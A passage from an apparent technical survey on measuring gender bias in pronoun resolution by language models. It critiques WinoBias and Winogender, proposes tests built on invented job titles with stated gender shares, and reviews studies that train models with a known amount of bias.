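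A drawback of pairing two occupations is that an error does not show which one caused it. The system may associate paramedics with men, nurses with women, or both. Testing the paramedic with other jobs helps only partly, because it only compares occupations with each other. If the system links "she" more strongly to the nurse than to the librarian, it must associate nurses with women more than it does librarians. Finding out whether it associates paramedics with men requires comparing them with a neutral person, which Winogender's participants provide.

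WinoBias can also miss a general preference for one gender. Suppose a system resolves every "he" correctly and every "she" incorrectly. Since "he" and "she" are about equally common in both conditions, the system will get about half the sentences right in each, and the gap between its pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical scores will be close to zero.

De Vassimon Manela and colleagues deal with this by having language models predict a hidden pronoun and calculating two figures. "Stereotype" is the difference in F1 between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, and "skew" is the difference in F1 between masculine and feminine pronouns. A model that always predicts "he" has no stereotype but a large skew toward the masculine. Among the models they tested, those with less skew tended to have more stereotype, so either figure alone could be misleading.

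They calculated these figures only on Type 2 sentences. They had earlier tested whether the models could identify whom the hidden pronoun refers to by replacing the occupations with "Alice" and "Bob", which makes only one pronoun correct. The standard version of BERT had F1 scores of about 95 on Type 2 but about 60 on Type 1. If a model can't identify whom the pronoun refers to, its choice of "he" or "she" is weak evidence of bias about either job.

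*Comparing Humans and Models on a Similar Scale* (Lior and Stanovsky, 2023) reports that "him" makes up 45% of the masculine pronouns in WinoBias but only 3% in Winogender. Most of the WinoBias uses must come from Type 2 sentences, whose pattern requires a pronoun after a verb, while Type 1 sentences mostly use "he" and "she". When a system does better on Type 2, the grammar may be helping it, but the pronoun form could also contribute.

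WinoBias has no "they", so it cannot test how systems treat neutral pronouns. Newer studies that use it have the same limitation. For example, the WinoBias results in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) cover only men and women.

### Sentences that nobody outside the project checked

Rudinger and colleagues had workers confirm the answers to their test sentences, but Zhao and colleagues report no such check. Zhang and colleagues argue that WinoBias avoids the usual problems with human judgement because its answers follow from the syntax. That is true of Type 2, but Type 1 answers depend on someone's judgement about the situation, such as who is more likely to be overwhelmed with clients.

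Blodgett and colleagues estimated from a sample that only 22% of Type 1 pairs and 38% of Type 2 pairs were free of the problems on their list, compared with 58% for Winogender. Some problems were just bad grammar, but others could affect the results. In one sentence, a supervisor berates an accountant "for his poor behavior", and the answer key links "his" to the supervisor. In another, a labourer persuades a clerk to give up because "he" or "she" was stronger, which adds a stereotype about strength to the one about jobs.

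If the answer key is wrong but the sentence is clear, a system that resolves the pronoun correctly will lose points whichever pronoun is used, and the gap should stay about the same. Ambiguous sentences are a bigger problem, because a system with no good clue may choose based on gender.

Lior and Stanovsky's experiment suggests that these flaws do not create an accuracy gap in people. They showed participants sentences from WinoBias and Winogender (about 78% from WinoBias) for less time than the participants normally needed to read them, then asked about the gender of one of the people. The participants' gap was 0.1 to 1.2 points, depending on the time allowed. Two neural coreference systems had gaps of 13.1 and 13.6 points on the same sentences.

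The comparison is useful but not quite fair to the systems. The 33 participants across the study's experiments had passed a qualification test and received feedback after each answer. Lior and Stanovsky suggest that they may have learned how the sentences worked. Still, the human gap was small, so it is hard to attribute the systems' much larger gap to the sentences alone.

### Occupations near 50%

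WinoBias divides its occupations at 50% women, so "she" is anti-stereotypical for a salesperson (48% women) but pro-stereotypical for an editor (52%). The documentation for AllenNLP, a software library for language research, includes a sentence that WinoBias treats as anti-stereotypical, in which a salesperson sells books to a librarian "because she was trying to sell them".

By the same calculation as for the surgeon and the nurse, there is little reason, based on employment shares, to use gender in such cases. In a sentence with a salesperson and an editor, "she" would refer to the editor with a probability of 0.52 / (0.52 + 0.48), or 52%. But with a carpenter and a secretary, "she" would refer to the secretary with a probability of 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.02), or about 98%. Both sentences would count equally towards the gap.

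Occupations near 50% therefore probably make the average gap smaller than it would be for strongly gendered jobs alone. Lior and Stanovsky's error analysis fits this, since the systems tended to make mistakes on occupations far from 50%. But a system can still strongly associate an occupation near 50% with one gender, because systems learn from texts rather than employment figures, and the two can differ sharply, as they do for managers.

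The cutoff also makes the labels unstable. If the share of women among salespeople rose by a few points, every pro-stereotypical sentence about them would become anti-stereotypical, and vice versa, without any change in the system. Winogender uses the same cutoff for its "gotcha" sentences, but its correlation with employment uses the shares themselves, so occupations at 48% and 52% count as nearly the same.

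## Fictional occupations: tests built on invented job titles

A model that links "she" to the secretary may have learned to do so from thousands of texts about secretaries, and a test that uses the word "secretary" can't exclude their influence. To avoid this, researchers can use a fictional occupation, an invented job title such as "morvist" that has no labour statistics and no history in the training text. They tell the model what proportion of morvists are women (the stated share), then check whether changing that figure changes whom the model links "he" and "she" to.

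No published coreference test appears to use invented occupations, so the design has no results of its own yet. Researchers have already tried most of its parts for other purposes.

### What real job titles bring along

Real job titles differ in more than gender. "Doctor" is much more common than "machinist", so models are trained on more examples of it. A title's gender associations in text can also differ greatly from the employment figures, as they did for managers. A researcher who sorts jobs by employment may therefore put some in groups that don't match the model's associations.

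Real job titles also make scores hard to compare across occupations, because each job needs sentences that suit it. Winogender gives each job its own two templates, so paramedics perform CPR and librarians help children choose books. If a system does worse on paramedics than on librarians, the reason may be that the sentences about CPR are harder. An invented title such as "morvist" fits any sentence that suits a person with a job, so all the invented titles can use the same templates.

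Other parts of the sentence may also have gender associations, including the verbs, the objects and the other person, such as Winogender's "homeowner" or the second occupation in WinoBias. Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on a sentence in which a chef mentions that a recipe "was crafted by" him or her. The model gave "her" 53% and "him" 47%. When "someone" replaced "the chef", "her" rose to 65%. Apparently "the chef" had made "him" more likely, while the rest of the sentence favoured "her". Across all the sentences, removing the occupation raised the average for "her" from 48% to 60%.

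Real jobs also make it hard to tell a stereotype from a masculine default, which is a preference for "he" when nothing in the text indicates gender. Lu and colleagues compared the internal scores for "he" and "she" in Clark and Manning's neural system. The scores differed by an average of 2.95 regardless of direction, and by 2.74 when jobs that leaned towards "she" counted as negative. Those jobs therefore contributed only (2.95 − 2.74) / 2, or about 0.1, of the 2.95.

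Nearly all the measured bias favoured "he". This could be because the system defaults to "he" for everyone, or because most of the jobs on the list appear mainly with "he" in its training texts. An invented job does not appear in those texts, so any bias towards "he" would have to come from something else.

### Inventing the titles

*WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) is the most similar published design. It replaces the word that determines the answer in a Winograd schema with an invented word and supplies a definition. In the sentence about the councilmen, "feared" becomes "plested", and "to plest" is defined as to be scared of something.

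To make such words, Eisenschlos and colleagues trained a simple program to combine one-, two- and three-letter sequences at random, according to how often each occurs in English. They discarded any result with a three-letter sequence that no English word contains, sorted the rest into five groups by how probable they were, and kept about 500 words in each group.

Job titles need further screening, because their endings can reveal gender. *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024) lists 52 sets of role nouns, such as "alderman", "alderwoman" and "alderperson". Lu and colleagues' list of gendered words for swapping has less regular pairs, including "usher" and "usherette" or "masseur" and "masseuse". An invented title should not resemble either word in such a pair. The "-ist" in "morvist" is safer, since it occurs in both "machinist" and "receptionist".

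*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba, Oseki and colleagues, 2024) found that a noun's ending strongly affected how a small language model handled singular and plural, even when the model had never seen the noun. The model had to choose the grammatical sentence from pairs that differed in "this" and "these". The nouns were artificial tags that did not appear in its training data. It got 47.0% right, roughly what guessing would give, but 80.5% when the plural tags had an ordinary English plural ending. A feminine ending such as "-ess" could plausibly work the same way.

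Even a title without a recognisable ending has familiar parts. Language models split rare words into pieces, so "morvist" might become "mor", "v" and "ist", each of which the model has seen in different words. Oba and colleagues used tags in their main experiments to avoid this. But the numbers that represent a new tag start out random, so tags are mainly useful to researchers who train their own models. Anyone testing a finished model has to accept word pieces and should use many different titles so that no single piece has much effect on the results.

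The sound of an invented title also matters, because one that ends in "-a" may remind a reader of women's names, and one like "morvin" of men's. In *The Gendered Language (R)Evolution*, people who read Greek were slower to respond to a masculine pronoun after a stereotypically female role noun, but not to a feminine pronoun after a stereotypically male one. The researchers attribute the difference to the form of the nouns, which looked masculine but didn't indicate the person's gender.

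A researcher can also measure the effect of endings instead of removing them. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) does this for real jobs in Dutch, where a "receptioniste" is a woman and a "receptionist" can be a man or a woman. Its 5,148 sentences vary the ending separately from the job's stereotype and the person's gender. An English test could give the same invented stem two endings and compare the results.

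A final check is to ask people, or the model itself, whether someone with an invented title such as "morvist" is more likely to be a man or a woman. It is better to drop titles whose ratings are far from the average for all the candidates, even if that average is not 50%, than to keep only titles rated at 50%. If people assume that most unknown workers are men, the titles rated at 50% are the ones that sound slightly feminine, and choosing them would hide the masculine default.

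### Sentences that suit any job

Lu and colleagues' list of 20 contexts is a good model for the sentences. People in any job can eat because they are hungry, run because they are late or sleep because they are tired. A few of the contexts seem less neutral, such as those about crying or losing a job through laziness.

These sentences mention only one person. They work for comparing a system's internal scores, but a system that has to choose a person can't choose the wrong one. An accuracy test needs a second person and a clue. The following sentences, adapted from a well-known Winograd schema, have both:

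| Sentence | Correct antecedent |
|---|---|
| The morvist thanked the visitor for all the help [pronoun] had received. | morvist |
| The morvist thanked the visitor for all the help [pronoun] had given. | visitor |
| The visitor thanked the morvist for all the help [pronoun] had received. | visitor |
| The visitor thanked the morvist for all the help [pronoun] had given. | morvist |

The morvist comes first in two sentences and second in two, and is the correct answer once in each position. Without this balance, a system that more often picks the first person mentioned could seem to favor the morvist. Position can also interact with gender. The four language models in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) chose stereotypically female jobs slightly more often when they were the object of the sentence, and stereotypically male jobs slightly more often when they were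 the subject.

The remaining words should have little connection with gender. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, measured such connections in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. For each word w they calculated

δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he")

where PMI, or pointwise mutual information, shows how much more often two words occur close together than chance would predict:

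PMI(w, g) = log [p(w, g) / (p(w) × p(g))]

Here p(w, g) is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and p(w) and p(g) are their separate probabilities. When one PMI is subtracted from the other, p(w) cancels out:

δ(w) = log [p(w, "she") / p(w, "he")] − log [p("she") / p("he")]

A word's own frequency does not affect its score. For example, a word that occurs 300 times near "he" and 100 times near "she" scores 0 if "he" is three times as common as "she" in the whole collection. A positive score means that the word is more strongly associated with "she", and a negative score means that it is more strongly associated with "he".

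Belem and colleagues judged each sentence by its most strongly gendered word. When they removed every sentence containing a word that scored above 0.65 or below −0.65, only 409 of 1,586 WinoBias pairs and 107 of 240 Winogender pairs remained. The job title was probably often the word that led to a sentence's removal. An invented title such as "morvist" has no counts from which to compute a score, so the method can screen only the words around it.

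### Stating who does the job

The test must then give the model the job's gender split, in a sentence such as "Of every 100 morvists, 90 are women and 10 are men." Another version reverses the numbers. Both versions should mention both genders. If a sentence stated only that 10% of morvists are women, the word "women" next to the title might lead the model to associate the job with women, even though most morvists would be men.

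Each title should appear with both shares, 90% and 10%. If "morvist" sounds a little masculine, the effect is present in both results and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. It does not cancel out of the average, so screening matters because any gender suggested by the sound of the titles will count as part of the default.

Each combination of title and template has 16 versions, which cross two shares, two pronouns, two positions and two correct antecedents. With 25 titles and 10 templates, the test has 4,000 items. Researchers can also generate new titles for each run, which helps if a model may have seen the old ones in training.

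WinoDict offers some evidence on whether models can use information about a new word. PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, was given five solved examples and got 78.6% of the problems based on original Winograd schemas right when they used invented words with definitions. It got 95.6% with the real words and 52.0%, close to chance, with invented words and no definitions. Human volunteers got 91.7% with invented words. PaLM did worse (72.2%) when the definition came before the sentence, and the longest definitions were the hardest.

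Current models are much stronger, and the morvist sentences are less demanding than those in WinoDict, where a model has to understand the invented word to find the answer. In the morvist sentences, the clue is "received" or "given", so a model can resolve the pronoun without knowing what a morvist does. Still, it would make sense to state the share briefly and to vary where it appears.

### Separating the default from the stated share

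The figures in this example are illustrative, not results. They are a system's accuracy on sentences in which the morvist is the correct antecedent.

| Stated share of women | Accuracy with "he" | Accuracy with "she" | "He" minus "she" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 95% | −6 |
| 10% | 95% | 79% | +16 |

The bias gap here is accuracy with "he" minus accuracy with "she". It contains both the default, which favours "he" in each row, and the effect of the stated share, which favours "she" in the first row and "he" in the second. Averaging the two gaps removes the effect of the share, and taking half their difference removes the default:

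masculine default = (gap at 90% + gap at 10%) / 2 = (−6 + 16) / 2 = 5

effect of the stated share = (gap at 10% − gap at 90%) / 2 = (16 + 6) / 2 = 11

Putting the two back together returns the original gaps, since 5 − 11 = −6 and 5 + 11 = 16.

Both results can be interpreted more simply as differences in accuracy. Averaged over the shares, the system gets 92% right with "he" and 87% with "she", a difference of 5 points. It gets 95% right when the pronoun matches the majority and an average of 84% when it doesn't, a difference of 11 points. These are much the same quantities as the "skew" and "stereotype" that de Vassimon Manela and colleagues calculated for WinoBias. But WinoBias uses different words for men's and women's jobs, whereas here the same titles serve as both.

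The formulas assume that a stated share of 90% women shifts the system towards "she" as much as a share of 10% shifts it towards "he". This may not hold when accuracy is close to 100%, because accuracy can then rise only slightly. Adding two conditions, one with a stated share of 50% and one with no stated share, can test the assumption. If the example's estimate is right, the gap should be about 5 points in both. The condition with no stated share is also the most direct measure of the default, because its text contains no information about gender.

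The test needs to be fairly large. With 100 independent sentences behind each of the four accuracies, the 95% margin of error on either result would be about 6 points, so a default of 5 could easily be due to chance. With 400 sentences, the margin would be about 3 points. Sentences that share a template or a title are not fully independent, so adding new templates and titles helps more than reusing old ones.

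There is another complication. A default of 5 points could mean that the system links "he" to the morvist too readily, or that it handles "he" better than "she" no matter whom the pronoun refers to. Sentences in which the visitor is the correct answer can separate these, because linking "he" to the morvist is then an error. Suppose the results for those sentences are:

| Stated share of women | Accuracy with "he" | Accuracy with "she" | "He" minus "she" (points) |
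|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 84% | +10 |
| 10% | 81% | 93% | −12 |

The average gap is now −1. If a is the general advantage of "he" and b is the morvist's extra attraction for "he", then a + b = 5 in the first table and a − b = −1 in the second, so a = 2 and b = 3. Half the difference between the gaps is −11, the same size as before but with the opposite sign. The sign should change if the stated share draws the matching pronoun towards the morvist, since this helps when the morvist is the right answer and hurts when the visitor is.

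Even b can be too small, because two-person sentences only show how much more masculine the morvist seems to the system than the visitor. If the system assumes that morvists and visitors are both men, "he" suits them equally well and the assumption doesn't affect its choice. Lu and colleagues' one-person contexts can reveal such a shared assumption if the system's internal scores are available.

### When using the stated share is an error

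In the ambiguous sentence "The morvist met the visitor before she went home", suppose that either person is equally likely to be going home and that the visitor is equally likely to be a man or a woman. If 90% of morvists are women, the same calculation as for the surgeon and the nurse gives the probability that "she" means the morvist:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 64%

With "he", it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. A model that uses the stated share here makes a reasonable inference from the only relevant information it has. Nobody can dispute the statistics either, because the test's designer invented them.

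In "The morvist thanked the visitor for all the help she had received", the person who received the help is the one giving thanks. Suppose this clue makes the morvist 1,000 times as likely as the visitor. With a stated share of 10% women, the odds for "she" are

1,000 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 200 to 1

in favour of the morvist. The share lowers the odds without changing the answer. A model that picks the visitor has given the share far too much weight or the clue far too little.

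The calculation also shows why the stated shares should not be extreme. If only one morvist in 10,000 were a woman, the odds would be 1,000 × 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.2, and the visitor would be the better guess. If the share were 0%, "she" could not refer to a morvist, and the sentence would contradict the information before it.

Testing both kinds of sentence helps to interpret a result of zero:

| Effect in ambiguous sentences | Effect in unambiguous sentences | Likely explanation |
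|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model uses the share only when it needs to |
| Yes | Yes | The share sometimes overrides the clue |
| No | No | The model ignored the share or did not understand it |
| No | Yes | Chance, or a fault in the templates |

Measured by the share, a model in the third row would score perfectly on the unambiguous sentences, but this would reveal little about how it treats a stereotype it has actually learned. A chatbot might also correctly answer that an ambiguous sentence is unclear, so for those sentences the researcher needs to compare probabilities or ask for a best guess.

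### Novel jobs in studies of children

Psychologists have used invented jobs for a similar reason. Children know that most nurses are women, so a girl's interest in nursing could come from the work itself or from who does it. In 2001, Lynn Liben, Rebecca Bigler and Holleen Krogh used invented jobs to study how workers' sex affects children's views of a job.

Two later experiments with American children aged 6 to 11, one with 98 participants and one with 65, varied the gender of the people doing a novel job and what the job offered, such as money, power or a chance to help others. In both experiments, children were more interested in jobs that people of their own gender did. Boys were more interested than girls in jobs that offered money, but only in the first experiment.

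The method of these studies carries over to coreference tests. The children had never heard of the jobs, so the researchers could decide who did them and observe the effect. The results don't predict how a model will resolve a pronoun, because the studies measured what children wanted to do.

### Sentences without gendered words

Belem and colleagues instead used real words with almost no connection to gender. They chose 500 words with scores close to 0, had ChatGPT write short sentences that combined each word with "he" or "she", and made a second version of each sentence with the other pronoun. They then removed unnatural sentences and any that contained a more strongly gendered word. One of their examples is "We appreciate that [pronoun]'s here."

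A model counted as neutral on a pair of sentences if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. On the set with the shortest sentences, the 28 models tested were neutral on only 9% to 41% of pairs. In the sentence about appreciating someone's presence, 22 models preferred "he". AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (2024), a summary of the research for a general audience, gives an opposite example, in which most models preferred "she" as the person who "plans adventurous vacations every year".

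Whether models favoured "he" or "she" depended on the sentences. Belem and colleagues compared the percentage of pairs on which a model favoured "she" with the percentage on which it favoured "he". On the WinoBias and Winogender sentences that passed the filter, eight of the larger models favoured "he" by 42 to 72 percentage points. On the shortest new sentences, the same models ranged from 52 points in favour of "he" to 58 in favour of "she".

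The preference for "he" may arise because the training text uses "he" more often than "she". A word scores 0 if it appears near "he" and "she" in the same ratio as words in general do, even if that ratio isn't one to one. If the text uses "he" three times as often, a model that reproduced it perfectly would make "he" three times as probable as "she" in a sentence made of words that score 0, and would fail the 1.65 rule. This can't explain why some models preferred "she", and Belem and colleagues found no obvious pattern in the sentences where they did.

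Lu and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of language models by putting the pronoun first. They compared the probability of "doctor" after "He is a" with its probability after "She is a", so it did not matter which pronoun was more common. The coreference version of the morvist test has the same advantage, because the pronoun is already in the sentence and the model only has to choose which person it refers to.

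### Defaults without a stereotype

Removing the occupation from a test does not make a model gender-neutral. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six language models to continue a story in which a talking animal says it must go somewhere. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and nothing indicated its gender. The models wrote 23,800 stories. About 1,300 readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, had previously continued almost the same story.

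| Author | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral pronoun or none | Masculine share of gendered stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 75% |
| OLMo 3 | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 93% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 62.7% | 1.7% | 35.6% | 97% |
| Mistral Medium | 27.9% | 0.2% | 71.9% | 99% |

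The last column is the number of masculine stories divided by the number of stories with a masculine or feminine animal. Mistral Medium wrote fewer masculine stories than people did, but when it gave an animal a gender, it almost always chose masculine. Counting only masculine stories would therefore make Mistral look fairer than people. A test that allowed only "he" and "she" would not show how often models use neither.

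Walsh, the senior author, suggests in UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) that AI companies use neutrality to avoid gender bias. She presents this as a hypothesis because outsiders can't see how the companies train their models. The models studied date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Words for animals also carry gender associations. Dogs were masculine in 66.6% of the stories, while birds were neutral in 96.3%. An invented job title should carry fewer associations than "dog", but it refers to a person, so "it" is not an option. The models hardly ever used "they" for a single animal, so it is hard to predict which pronoun they would use for a "morvist".

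Neutral words for people provide closer evidence. In *ProText* (2026), which tests how models handle gender in longer texts, models defaulted to masculine pronouns more often than feminine ones for nouns such as "healthcare worker". But the default is not always masculine. In *More of the Same* (2025), language models wrote biographies of people in various occupations, and women outnumbered men on average. The default in the morvist test could therefore be negative, which would mean a preference for "she".

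### What invented jobs leave out

A model may need to know what morvists do, especially if the test uses longer texts, but any description can bring stereotypes back. If morvists look after small children or repair engines, the model can guess their gender from the work, whatever gender split the text states. Sabir and Sharma found that the objects in their sentences tended to favour "her", while the verbs tended to favour "him". The studies of children suggest varying the description separately from the workers' gender and measuring both effects.

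The design also depends on English, in which a new job title can be gender-neutral. In French, "morvist" would usually need "un" or "une", and the masculine form often serves for people of unknown gender. Doyen and Todirascu (2026), in *Man Made Language Models?*, found such masculine forms in about 28% of six models' responses to French prompts that contained none. In a French test of invented titles, a masculine default would be hard to separate from ordinary grammar.

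The biggest limitation of tests with invented job titles is that they don't measure bias about real jobs. They measure how a model uses a stereotype it has just been given, not the stereotypes it has already learned. A model could resolve pronouns for the invented job "morvist" without bias and still link every nurse to "she", so checking whether a system is fair to male nurses requires testing it on sentences about nurses.

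Real and invented titles could appear in the same templates, with the same stated share. Suppose the share is 50% and the gap between "he" and "she" is +5 points for invented jobs but −14 for secretaries. The 19-point difference would estimate what the model associates with the word "secretary" beyond its general default.

That estimate would bring back some of the problems with real titles, such as word frequency. It also rests on the doubtful assumption that the model accepts the stated share equally for real and invented titles. When Eisenschlos and colleagues gave new meanings to existing words instead of invented ones, PaLM's accuracy fell from 78.6% to 75.6% on the Winograd problems and from 68.5% to 60.4% on those from WinoGrande. A model trained on text about many female secretaries may discount a statement that half of secretaries are men, but it has no training data about morvists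 that would conflict with the stated share.

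## Models trained with a known amount of bias

Suppose one model has a bias gap of 10 points on WinoBias and another has a gap of 5. The first may be twice as biased as the second, or only slightly more, or the difference may come from something other than bias. Testing other ordinary models won't show which is true, because nobody knows how strongly any of them associates jobs with gender.

Researchers can get around the problem by training a model with a known amount of bias. For example, they can train it on text in which 70% of the pronouns that refer to plumbers are feminine, then check whether a test recovers the 70%. If the test gives the same score to a model trained on text with 30% feminine pronouns, it does not measure this kind of bias. The training text sets the share in this method, whereas a sentence in the prompt sets it in the morvist test.

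### A chosen share for each of 258 occupations

In *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) trained BERT with a known amount of gender bias, using 258 real occupations. They gave each occupation a random probability of taking the masculine pronoun, so a nurse might be "he" 60% of the time. They then put the occupations into 30 templates, such as "the [occupation] enjoyed [his/her] lunch", and chose each pronoun according to the occupation's probability.

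They then fine-tuned BERT on these sentences, that is, they continued training the finished model on a small amount of new text. They hid only the pronouns, so BERT had to learn how likely each pronoun was for each occupation.

The researchers varied both the average probability across occupations (11 values, from 25% to 75% masculine) and how widely the occupations spread around it (6 values). They trained five models for each combination, 330 in total. The average corresponds to what de Vassimon Manela and colleagues call skew, and the spread to what they call stereotype.

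Chance also affects the bias that a model receives. Schröder and colleagues held back 30% of the sentences, which left about 21 per occupation for training. If the chosen probability is 60%, the actual share in 21 sentences will typically be off by

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 21) = 0.107

or about 11 percentage points. They therefore compared the models mainly with the shares in the actual training sentences.

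### Which scores recovered the shares

The first check used 20 new templates, such as "the [occupation] lost [his/her] job". Schröder and colleagues averaged BERT's probability of the masculine pronoun for each occupation and compared it with the training share. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 if the points lie exactly on a straight line and 0 if a line explains none of the variation. A model counted as having learned its bias only if its R² exceeded 0.7.

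This shows that BERT can generalize a chosen bias to sentences it has not seen. But the researchers used the pronoun predictions to decide which models to study, so those models fit well partly because of that selection.

They then tested four scores that use only the embeddings. All four rely on the cosine of the angle between two words' embeddings, which is close to 1 when the embeddings point in nearly the same direction. WEAT, by Aylin Caliskan and colleagues, is an occupation's average cosine with masculine words minus its average cosine with feminine words. SAME, which Schröder and colleagues propose, rescales that difference to make it comparable between models.

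| Measure | Average fit with training shares (R²) | Variation between models given the same bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun predictions | above 0.7, by selection | 9.6% |
| SAME | about 0.4 | 12.1% |
| WEAT | about 0.4 | 15.0% |
| Direct Bias | about 0.1 | 30.6% |
| MAC | about 0 | not reported |

MAC fails because it averages an occupation's distances (1 minus the cosine) from masculine and feminine words instead of comparing the two distances. An occupation with cosines of 0.2 and 0.6 has distances of 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.6. An occupation with cosines of 0.4 and 0.4 also averages 0.6, although it is equally close to both sets of words.

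Direct Bias compares each occupation with a single "gender direction", the direction in which pairs such as "he" and "she" vary most. This direction does not always best separate masculine from feminine words. It was about 18 degrees away from the average difference between the two groups of words in models where Direct Bias did much worse than SAME, and about 11 degrees away in models where the two scores did similarly well.

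Even WEAT and SAME worked well on some models and badly on others. Schröder and colleagues suggest that some models may represent the bias in a way that affects pronoun predictions but not cosines. The scores were especially poor at detecting an overall preference for one gender. Only a variant of SAME designed to detect it was significantly related to the average preference in the models' pronoun predictions (R² = 0.21).

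BERT already associated nurses with women before the researchers assigned the occupation a random gender ratio, so its earlier training may have made the results less clear. Using fictional occupations could fix this. The experiment also didn't test coreference, since it measured only which pronoun was likely.

### Changing how often men appear

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples*, used ordinary sentences from news and books instead of templates. They fine-tuned BERT and a related model, ALBERT, on 11 mixtures of sentences with feminine words and sentences with masculine words, ranging from all feminine to all masculine. They correlated the share of masculine sentences with five published bias scores.

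A template-based score had the lowest correlation for both models and both kinds of text, between 0.09 and 0.25. The best score, which uses the likelihood of whole sentences, had correlations between 0.34 and 0.60. Kaneko and colleagues conclude that the template-based score is inaccurate.

That conclusion is too strong. With 11 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level. The training mixtures also changed how often men appeared, not which jobs they had. A model trained only on sentences about men may prefer "he" for nurses as well as carpenters, so there is no reason to expect a score designed to detect stereotypes to rise steadily with the share of men in the training data.

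The researchers' own template test detected the bias they had trained into the models. They had the models fill in "[blank] is a [occupation]" for jobs without a strong stereotype, such as writer. Unmodified BERT gave "he" a probability of 0.48 and "she" 0.28. After training on an even mixture of masculine and feminine sentences, both were close to 0.5, and "he" became more likely as the share of masculine sentences rose. When that share was above 80%, the probability of "he" exceeded it, and the same happened with "she" near the feminine extreme.

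### Swapping pronouns during pretraining

Fine-tuning adds a bias to a finished model, but Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, intervened during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large collection of general text. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). The developers of OLMo 2 publish its training data and copies of the model saved during training, so researchers can return to a saved copy, edit the text that comes next, and resume training.

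Nadkarni and colleagues gave the models WinoBias sentences and asked which of the two people the pronoun referred to. They selected the pairs that a model got right with the pro-stereotypical pronoun and wrong with the anti-stereotypical one. In the next batch of training text, they found every document that mentioned a profession from these pairs and changed all its pro-stereotypical pronouns to the other gender. The table shows how much text this affected.

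| Model | Stereotype | WinoBias pairs | Documents changed | Words or word pieces changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | male | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion | female | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7 billion | male | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | female | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The bias gap (here, accuracy with pro-stereotypical pronouns minus accuracy with anti-stereotypical ones) shrank in all four cases. The smaller model had the larger gap and the larger reduction. So how a model resolves pronouns is affected by how often pronouns and professions occur together in the training text, and changing fewer than 1 in 100 words or word pieces is enough to make a difference.

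These gaps are not comparable with the 21.1 points that Zhao and colleagues reported for coreference systems, because Nadkarni and colleagues chose the pairs in a way that made the initial gap 100 points. Some of the errors behind that gap were probably due to chance, and repeating the same training gives slightly different models, so the gap should shrink somewhat even without swapping. To account for this, they also retrained on the unedited text and compared the two results, with three runs of each. However, the smallest group has only 18 pairs, so a single answer accounts for 5.6 points.

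Nadkarni and colleagues call their interventions only partially effective. In a parallel experiment on facts, they replaced the documents that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as France and Paris. The models learned fewer of these facts, but their accuracy was still 31 to 67 points higher than if they had always given the most common answer, so the edit left much of the learning unexplained. Replacing every document that mentioned either part stopped the learning completely, but changed far more text.

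The remaining gender bias could come from earlier batches, which the researchers left unchanged, or from words other than pronouns. If "Mary is a nurse. She works nights" becomes "Mary is a nurse. He works nights", the text still connects nurses with a woman's name. The method also changes pronouns that refer to other people in the document, so it does not produce a known share of male nurses. Because it compares only two conditions, original and swapped, it cannot show the effect of a change half as large.

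### New nouns from a few examples

A model may need only a little text to learn the gender of a new word. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024), in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*, studied this in French, where every noun is masculine or feminine. They trained two small language models on French Wikipedia, a transformer (the design behind today's large models) and an LSTM (an older design).

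Each new noun's embedding started as the average of the embeddings of two existing nouns with similar meanings and opposite genders, such as "bague" (ring, feminine) and "bracelet" (masculine). The models then trained on one to ten sentences that revealed the new noun's gender, for example through the article "le" or "la". Training could change only the embeddings. The test used a different sign of gender, such as whether the model gave a higher probability to "vert" or "verte" (green) after the noun.

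After one sentence with an article, the LSTM chose the right form of the adjective 96.5% of the time for masculine nouns and 82.4% for feminine ones. The transformer learned more slowly. After five sentences, it averaged 98.0% for masculine nouns and 88.6% for feminine ones across two tests. More than ten examples would have added little. The masculine advantage mostly disappeared when the models learned from adjectives or participles and had to choose between "lequel" and "laquelle" (which).

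Twenty-five French speakers did a similar task after one example, and they too favoured the masculine. Unlike the models, they did so most strongly with "lequel" and "laquelle", where their accuracy on feminine nouns was close to chance.

Grammatical gender differs from a stereotype. The French word for table is feminine in every correct sentence, though people don't think of a table as a woman. But an occupation can be 30% women, so a model has to learn a proportion from conflicting examples. Still, the study shows that a model can learn a new word's gender from a few sentences and apply it in other kinds of sentence, and that it may learn one gender more easily than the other.

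### From training shares to a dose-response curve

A dose-response curve shows how an effect changes with the amount of its cause. None of these studies includes one for coreference, but combining their methods with invented job titles could produce one. The dose would be the share of feminine pronouns among those that refer to a title in the training data, and the response would be the model's score on a bias test.

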